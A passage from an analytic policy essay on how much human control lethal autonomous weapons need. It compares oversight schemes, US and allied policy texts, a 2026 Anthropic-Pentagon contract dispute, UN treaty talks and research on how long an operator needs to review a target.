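On the coast, planners could restrict the munition to emissions that only military radars produce. They could also confine it to a few square kilometres, limit its search to twenty minutes instead of several hours, and have it destroy itself if it strayed. Boulanin and colleagues would then ask whether the users were reasonably certain of the attack's effects and had exercised their own judgement in deciding to use force.

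At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts applied these measures to fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every attack, though most would need all three kinds of control. Weapons aimed at people would probably always need a supervisor or an operator's approval, because a lawful target can surrender or be wounded at any moment. For weapons aimed at objects, limits on the weapon and its surroundings might be enough in a few narrow cases.

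Supervision has its own requirements, which the ICRC (2019) lists as awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. An abort order that takes a minute to arrive is useless once a munition has begun its dive.

The work also needs people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research Boulanin and colleagues cite, calculated how many a group of robots requires:

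Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nh is the number of humans, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads they carry, with one more person as a safety officer. By this formula, one munition with one payload would need three people, and ten such munitions would need 21. Errors may go unnoticed if there are too few people, and coordination becomes inefficient if there are too many. An army that buys loitering munitions to save on personnel is unlikely to welcome these staffing levels.

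The approach is weakest when planners rely on limits alone. Anja Dahlmann, a researcher who spoke at the 2018 UN talks, called this "boxed autonomy", according to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). People gather the information and set the safeguards in advance, and the machine follows fixed procedures if it detects a problem. If an enemy crew drives a mobile radar up to a school inside the permitted area, the munition can still attack without exceeding its limits.

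Boulanin and colleagues can reply that a smaller box and a shorter flight make such a surprise less likely, and that these limits still work when an enemy jams the radio link. The limits are therefore a good backup for a human check, but they cannot replace someone who could see the school. "Reasonable certainty" also leaves a government a lot of room to decide that it has done enough. In 2021 the ICRC itself called for firmer rules, including bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict.

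### Control from design to command

Others think the debate pays too much attention to the last moments of an attack, since people influence what a weapon does at many stages of its life. *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a paper the United Kingdom submitted to the UN talks in August 2018, discusses human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles". A touchpoint is not always a checkpoint, because some of the people involved, such as an engineer who writes a target profile, do not review individual attacks.

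The UN expert group's report that year divided the process in a similar way. In Boulanin and colleagues' summary, people can exercise control during early study, research and development, acquisition, deployment, use, and assessment after use. The UK government said in 2023 that it builds accountability measures into a weapon's whole life cycle, starting with the concept.

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, uses a routine mission to argue for considering more than the decision to fire. An F-16 pilot bombs a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. The attack is planned, but the surroundings change as each side acts, so the crew also has to follow the steps used for targets that appear at short notice. The bombs steer towards coordinates whose accuracy depends heavily on work done before the pilot arrives. *Coupling levels of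 abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) similarly argues that the debate over fully autonomous weapons ignores how armed forces plan and make decisions.

The American research organisation CNA (2018) looked at recent battlefield experience and concluded that focusing narrowly on the "trigger pull" would not adequately protect civilians. If intelligence officers have labelled a civilian convoy as military, for example, an operator who sees only that label may approve the strike. CNA recommended a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. It puts more weight on reducing mistaken attacks than on having a person make the final decision.

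This is a good reason to add earlier checks, but it doesn't justify dropping the last one. The Dutch government has favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that such control is of little use for targets that appear during a mission, such as a coastal radar that planners had not located.

Responsibility may also become so widely shared that nobody feels bound to stop the attack. In 2024 the UK government partly addressed this concern by saying that its life-cycle approach does not shift command accountability on to developers. Those who decide to use the weapon must understand its expected effect and remain accountable for it. A court would then know whom to question, but the policy doesn't ensure that anyone will notice the school. Boulanin and colleagues accept that several people may share control, provided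 that dividing the roles strengthens it.

Britain said it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons, but it defined them as systems able to understand "higher-level intent". Article 36 objected that no such system was technologically achievable, so the promise did not cover the weapons closest to development.

### Arkin's software check

The roboticist Ronald Arkin would put the final check in the weapon's own software. His "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, is a program that checks each proposed attack before the weapon can fire. Engineers give it rules drawn from the law of armed conflict and the orders for the mission. The program permits an attack only if at least one rule requires it and none forbids it. It also estimates the harm to civilians and can look for a less destructive way to strike, or block the attack.

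Suppose the radar-hunting munition carried such a program and a map of the coast's schools. It could compare the radar's position with the map and abort its dive, even with the radio link jammed. Boulanin and colleagues describe a simpler safeguard of this kind, a programmed list of places the weapon must not strike. But the map would not show whether the school was occupied, or that a warehouse had become a clinic the day before.

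The governor can therefore apply its rules only to the data it receives. If the sensors mistake a bus for a missile launcher, the program will correctly apply the rules for missile launchers and allow an unlawful attack. Arkin has acknowledged that engineers must solve very hard problems, including making machines much better at telling targets apart, and he did not assume that they would succeed. Even if a machine behaved better than soldiers on average, a person would still have the fail-safe role that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe, because people and machines make different kinds of mistakes and a person could catch some of the machine's.

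The governor is easier to justify as an addition to human approval, the kind of partnership Wallach favours. Replacing the operator with it would leave the accountability and moral agency roles unfilled unless the commander who launched the weapon could fill them.

The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment, and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) takes a different position from both Arkin and his critics. It maintains that the people who use a weapon can make the legal judgement about whether a target is a military objective, so nobody has to program the weapon to make it. On that view, the weapon does not need a governor, and it does not necessarily need a human checkpoint after launch.

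### The same munition under each scheme

The table shows how each scheme would apply to the munition over the coast if planners knew the area to search but not where each radar was.

| Scheme | Who decides | When | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | An operator who knows what is in the area and has time to deliberate | Before the dive | No attack |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | An operator who chooses from the radars the munition reports | Before the dive | No attack |
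| Boulanin and colleagues | Planners who set the limits, usually with a supervisor | Before launch and during flight | The attack goes ahead within the limits, unless a fail-safe ends it |
| Distributed control | Designers, legal reviewers, planners and the commander | From design to launch, and later if orders require it | The attack goes ahead, unless orders require approval |
| Ethical governor | Software, using rules that people wrote | Just before the dive | The software decides without waiting for a person |

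Both Sharkey's scheme and Amoroso and Tamburrini's would require changes to the munition. It would need a radio link, and the operator would need a way to see the target area, such as a camera on the munition or a second aircraft.

Jamming the link would prevent an attack under either of those schemes but not necessarily under the other three, so an army that expects heavy jamming has a military reason to prefer preset limits or software. But jamming also cuts off the pictures that would show the army's operators who is near the radar, so they know least about the attacks that go ahead without approval.

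## What do laws and military policies require today?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict still applies, but lawyers disagree about whether it requires a person to check that an attack is lawful. Military policies mostly require that people can exercise judgement at some point in the process, and a commander may do that before launch. US policy lets a weapon attack without anyone approving the strike at the time.

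Some texts also require a means of stopping the weapon, but that requirement alone does not oblige anyone to review the attack. The table applies the distinction to four American texts as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Must a person decide during the attack? | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Latest known version; a revision was due in September | No | Only for some weapons |
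| Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Approved but unpublished | No such duty reported | No such duty reported |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (June 2026) | In force | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Senate committee's defence bill (June 2026) | Not known to be law | Only to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Yes |

### Judgement without a human in the loop

In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase.

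In *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, interprets human judgement as broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The standard does not require manual control or a human in the loop.

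A commander sending a radar-hunting munition over the coast could therefore meet the standard before launch by studying the search area and the emissions the seeker will accept, and nobody would have to confirm each radar as a target after launch.

Pentagon officials have described the policy in stronger terms than its text supports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive, however, defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further input from an operator after activation, and it sets out a procedure for approving them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

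The officials may be describing current practice. In June 2026, one told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Even if that is accurate, the department could change its practice without violating its own directive.

The directive is more specific about controls. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the department classes a weapon as "operator-supervised", operators must also be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". However, the department can also approve autonomous weapons outside this class.

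For weapons that use AI, one of the department's five ethical principles for AI also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle does not specify whether a person must be able to do this remotely. A fail-safe that destroys a malfunctioning munition might satisfy the principle without an operator, but it would not help if the munition worked correctly and the radar stood beside an occupied school.

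The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks and their consequences to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. It does not promise to eliminate mistaken attacks, and it says that minimising failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

### The senior review

The directive's mandatory human decision points come during procurement. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

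Before development, the officials check the design and plans. They must verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgement, that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests and training. Engineers must have shown, for instance, that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and the department must have a way to detect changes in the weapon's data or surroundings that could make it fail.

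An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This partly addresses Wallach's later concern that an operator cannot tell whether a software update has made targeting less reliable. The requirement only helps if someone recognises that the update is substantial, which may be hard when a small software change has unexpected effects.

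Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- *Semi-autonomous weapons*, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode.
- *Supervised defensive weapons* that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects.
- *Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels*, again only against objects.
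- *Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force* to objects.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles goes further than Amoroso and Tamburrini's, which covers only places or vehicles with people in them. Losing an uncrewed boat costs money and may endanger a mission, but it is less serious morally than losing a ship's crew.

Whether a weapon is considered autonomous depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. Selecting means choosing a specific target or group, such as one radar or a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general type, such as a model of tank. A munition sent to find any radar of a certain type is therefore autonomous and needs the senior review. A missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on.

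Software may also guide a semi-autonomous weapon through the last part of its flight. Many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war have AI that takes control for the final 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Under the American definition, such a drone would be semi-autonomous as long as an operator had selected its target, so the policy would not require senior review or any human check during those 500 metres.

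In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved may also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. Such requests are most likely in wartime. The general standard of human judgement would still apply, but commanders would be deciding how to use a weapon that had not been through the department's most demanding check.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review has restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a defence official refused to tell campaigners whether any had since. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but the report goes to committees and may not be made public.

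When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on development. Most of the additions were ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials. This guidance can help engineers design a better interface by telling them early on what reviewers will ask, but it does not give the operator a decision to make.

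### Software, staffing and speed

The directive covers only weapons, so decision-support software can fall outside it even when the software chooses which targets people see. If a program mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one and ranks it as the top target, the munition sent to destroy the radar may have gone through the review even though the program did not.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap by bringing earlier stages of an attack under review. It would also raise a practical question about where the weapon begins, because the same software may handle intelligence that never leads to a strike.

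Even rules that cover a system may have limited effect if nobody has the time or knowledge to apply them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Some of the projects helped to identify targets, while others processed surveillance or supported tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these results:

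| Question | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| Said that requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which the director of the GAO review described as guidance that the department wants people to implement. The office that teaches staff about them was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The ten projects surveyed are a small share of the more than 300 under way, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show how often finished weapons violate the tenets. Three officials were uncertain about monitoring, which matters because nobody may notice if an unmonitored system begins to behave differently after it is fielded.

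The Pentagon is also shortening some reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons calls for lawyers to finish reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials may grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules for operating these weapons. Ten days may be enough to review an interceptor similar to one already in service, but Wallach's point about repeated testing suggests it would be too short for a system that learns.

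### The new doctrine and the overdue revision

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document is unclassified, but the department has not released it.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). It adds that the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress may require US forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems" (out of the loop).

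The chapter is a forecast and does not order commanders to stop approving attacks. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. But the document describes having a human in the loop only as current practice, so the Pentagon could drop it when the technology improves.

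Some targeting experts hope that more automation could also prompt better human checks. For example, software might compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. If a map showed a school next to the radar site, the software could trigger a review that the operator would not otherwise have made. This check would miss a school too new to appear on the map.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI.

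The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action, but it does not require a person to approve attacks. It mentions human oversight only once, to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. It also orders a classified annex, so some of the relevant rules may never become public.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) still described the update as yet to come in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No public report had confirmed a new directive by early December, but this does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but that notice is not a public announcement.

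The Pentagon has begun to organise forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The next day the army's acting secretary directed the service to create autonomous units across aviation, armour, artillery and other formations, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The army also wants to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" (systems that deliver artillery or missile strikes) by the 2028 fiscal year.

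The command is still a proposal, but these plans come close to the kind of defence planning that Wallach warned in 2015 would end the chance to limit autonomous weapons. If he was right, a human decision point will be harder to add after the army has chosen its units, equipment and training.

### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which supplied its AI model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks, had a prominent contract dispute over human decisions on lethal force. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

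Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force. The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve. The demand for a human decision is closer to Wallach's approval rule, but the contract would have limited only the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's software.

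On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service. An appeals court later upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

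The June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

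The government has a reasonable case that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to use force, and that a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war. But Anthropic's limit mattered because the public rules contained no equivalent. "Any lawful use" includes autonomous attacks if the law allows them, and US policy does not forbid them. Because suppliers cannot insist on a human decision, the Pentagon or Congress would have to require one.

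### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

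The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that would make it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack. The weapon must have fail-safes that allow manual control, send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

On a plain reading, a munition that nobody can contact after launch would not qualify under the draft. This would make the draft stricter than the current directive, under which three officials could approve such a munition. The draft would still let a supervised munition attack without approval, and it would not expressly require the operator to consider each strike.

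The required records could help investigators after a mistaken attack. If the munition hit a school, they could find out whether the seeker had misread an emission or correctly found a radar next to the building. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal faults before they kill someone. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

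The draft is strictest about nuclear weapons. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, so a president could personally make the final decision while relying on a target list produced by software.

Lawmakers seem not to have settled the defence bill's final text by early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the bill's support for the new command as uncertain. The Senate committee's rules on human judgement could not bind anyone unless they survived negotiations with the House of Representatives.

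### Britain, NATO and "meaningful human control"

British defence policy also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 promoted and governments took up at the UN talks. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's framework for defence AI calls for meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". Joint Service Publication 936, a British directive of November 2024, uses "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

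None of these phrases by itself creates a decision point. A British commander could argue that a careful decision to launch is appropriate involvement for a radar-hunting munition over an empty sea, while the same wording could require an operator to approve each strike over a town. This flexibility is sensible if commanders judge the context honestly, but it gives an operator no fixed rule to cite when a superior wants the attack to go faster.

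The American term "judgment" is no more precise than "control", though the difference matters somewhat in practice. A person can exercise judgment once, before launch, and then have no influence over the weapon. It is harder to say that person is in control an hour later, when a mobile radar has moved next to a school. Campaigners therefore regard the American standard as weaker, although the British wording about context could lead to the same result.

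The evidence that Britain may relax its approach is weak. A line in the Russian news article *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, from 72news.ru, repeats a newspaper's summary of a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. This third-hand claim gives no detail about the weapons or whether a person would still approve the attack, and it does not establish that British policy has changed.

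### The UN talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Many governments want to add one on autonomous weapons. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, its expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding, A News reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The elements are a basis for further talks and do not themselves require any army to add a human decision point.

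Governments came to Geneva divided over binding rules. The ICRC wanted them to draft such rules within a year, and the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo supported its call. Nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia opposed them. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

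On 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to A News. The UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026.

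The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. It still wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, as it proposed in 2021. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral problem that better technology cannot fix. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

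These proposals would ban weapons that autonomously target people, even if an operator had a minute to veto each attack. Under the ICRC's approach, a radar-hunting munition might remain legal because it targets objects, subject to restrictions on where, when and how armies could use it. Human approval would be required only if states wrote it into the instrument as one of those restrictions.

Support for a treaty is broad. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. But the CCW works by consensus, so if the talks stay there, any one member, including the United States, Russia or Israel, can block a binding protocol when the two years end in late 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would not bind countries that refused to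 join.

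## How long must a pause last, and what must the person do in it?

Wallach, Sharkey and the Pentagon all ask for human judgement without setting a minimum time for it. According to The Cove, Australia's published doctrine similarly sets no standard for a commander who approves an AI-written recommendation in under 90 seconds.

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the US group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in the group's 2026 paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack it leads to. She wants Congress to write this minimum into law.

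Viteznik imagines an intelligence officer on a destroyer. Her screen recommends attacking a small, fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 percent. She has time to read the score but not to ask what might account for the other 6 percent, or whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat comes from it. She approves the strike, and the system logs her approval.

The five-second delay would be the default for lethal decisions about people or "platforms", such as boats, when the decision is not time-critical. Viteznik exempts systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from anti-tank weapons and react within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the delay for operational need, or require a longer one where many civilians are present, the target is ambiguous or the consequences are hard to reverse.

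Viteznik doesn't specify whether the five seconds would come with an approval gate or with a veto window, which Sharkey would reject. The starting point also matters, because if the five seconds begin when the software issues its recommendation, they could pass while the operator is looking at another screen.

### The evidence for five seconds

Viteznik takes her lower limit from studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars. On her reading, drivers need about three seconds to gain minimal awareness of their surroundings, keep improving until about seven seconds, and gain little after that. Her upper limit comes from research on combat identification (telling enemies from friends), in which position data that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse. She chose five seconds because it is midway between three and seven and well below ten.

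She doesn't name the driving studies, but her figures resemble the results of one laboratory experiment. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 young adults animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's viewpoint. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a diagram and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own.

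Participants did better after longer clips. Three seconds was enough to learn which lane each car was in. Their count of the cars was about as accurate after 7 seconds as after 20, and their placement of the cars stopped improving at about 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested. In an earlier pilot with seven people, the shortest time after which anyone felt safe to take over was three seconds, but participants generally wanted about 12.

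Lu and colleagues did not test five seconds, but between three and seven seconds their participants improved only slightly at counting the cars (by 0.11 standard deviations), placing them (0.16) and judging their speed (0.26). They improved more, by 0.56, at reproducing the overall layout. An operator given five seconds instead of three might therefore get a better sense of the whole scene without judging the individual objects in it much more accurately.

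Studies of whether drivers notice hidden dangers suggest that a few more seconds can matter more. For *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, researchers at SWOV, a Dutch road-safety institute, had 50 people play a tablet game while a simulated car drove itself. Drivers who got four seconds' warning before taking over looked at 29 percent of the places where a hazard might emerge. Those who got six seconds looked at 47 percent, which still left more than half unchecked.

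*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice a hidden hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. EE World reported that drivers in another study took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Lu and colleagues concluded that no single warning time suits every situation, because people need longer in more complex traffic.

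Viteznik's upper limit is less well founded because Viteznik confuses old information with time spent thinking. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, describe blue-force tracking, which shows soldiers where friendly units are so that they don't fire on them. A soldier whose display runs ten seconds late may see where a friendly patrol used to be, but the display can keep updating while an operator spends ten seconds reviewing a target. The finding is a good reason to keep the data current, but it doesn't show that ten seconds of review does any harm. A long review can be dangerous for other reasons, such as giving the enemy time to fire first.

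### What an operator can understand in five seconds

Viteznik relies on a three-level model of situational awareness, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the researcher Mica Endsley. *Perception* is noticing what is there, *comprehension* is understanding what those things mean together, and *projection* is anticipating what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before it. The table applies these levels to an operator reviewing a target for the radar-hunting munition.

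| Level | What the operator must grasp | What the driving experiment suggests about time |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is a radar beside a building, and a bus on the road | Most gains came within 7 to 12 seconds |
| Comprehension | The building is a school and is in use today | The experiment did not measure this |
| Projection | The bus will reach the school before the munition does | Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds |

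Five seconds might be enough to perceive a simple scene. More time alone may not help the operator comprehend it, because the relevant facts may not be on the screen. An operator could stare at a grey roof for a minute without learning that it covers a school, or how much destroying the radar would help the campaign.

Driving is an imperfect stand-in for targeting. A weapons operator may need more time than a driver, because a driver sees the road directly and looks for familiar things such as cars and pedestrians, while an operator often sees symbols that software has chosen and has to work out whether one of them is wrong. But an operator who has watched the area for an hour may need less time, since many simulator drivers were busy with something else until the warning came. Lu and colleagues think their experiment may underestimate the time drivers need, because their participants were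 alert and knew what they would have to do.

The driving research therefore supports Viteznik's claim that a review can be too short, but it is weaker evidence that five seconds is long enough. If people struggle to locate six cars in one second, an operator is unlikely to verify a target in that time. However, someone who can locate the cars in five seconds might still miss a mislabelled school.

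Viteznik also cites a Patriot air-defence crew that shot down a British Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to her, the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and the missile hitting it. The case gives some reason to doubt that a five-second pause would help, but it doesn't prove that ten seconds of review is useless, because the missile's flight took up part of that time. Viteznik concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the accident, and argues only that the delay would make a fix possible.

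A legal minimum could still help rule out sham reviews. No commander could claim that a person had considered a strike if the approval was logged after half a second. But commanders might treat the minimum as sufficient. Under a five-second minimum, an operator could approve 12 attacks a minute, or 720 an hour, without breaking the rule.

### Does the waiver swallow the rule?

The exemption for incoming munitions is easy to defend, and Wallach, Amoroso and Tamburrini all accept something similar. The waiver is a bigger problem because a commander could use it to remove the five-second delay in a hurried fight, where the delay would make a difference. The default might not apply in such a fight anyway. When a decision is not time-critical, an operator usually has more than five seconds even without the rule.

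In Viteznik's own example, the boat on the officer's screen is armed and closing on an aircraft carrier and its escorts, so a commander would have a strong case for waiving the delay. The rule would help more when an operator approves a long queue of planned strikes out of habit, which would be a worthwhile improvement but doesn't address the problem in her example.

ARI also cites the existing American air defence systems Aegis and Patriot as precedents, because they give supervisors a few seconds to intervene. Viteznik puts these windows in "the low single-digit seconds". She also says that people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness, so some of these windows may be too short for real review.

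Congress could narrow the waiver by requiring a senior officer outside the immediate fight to grant it in advance for a particular mission, with an expiry date and a record of every attack made under it. A regional commander, for instance, could decide before a mission whether its crews may skip the delay.

Congress could also set a longer minimum for weapons that can wait. Five seconds is a tiny fraction of a Mini Harpy's flight time. An operator could often spend several minutes examining a radar site while the munition circled, unless the radar was about to move or guide a missile at an aircraft.

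### Making the operator think

People may not use a delay to think. Psychologists have tried to solve a similar problem with *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick, automatic judgement and make a person reason before deciding. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these methods originated in fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor might have to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out", or consider another explanation for a patient's symptoms before making a diagnosis.

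Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online participants. Participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, and the researchers made it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

In two ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The results below are for picking the right ingredient to remove.

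| Result | No AI | Ordinary AI designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost by using it, but participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, because the AI was usually right. An army that judged such a design by average accuracy might therefore reject it, even though a checkpoint is mainly meant to catch the machine's errors.

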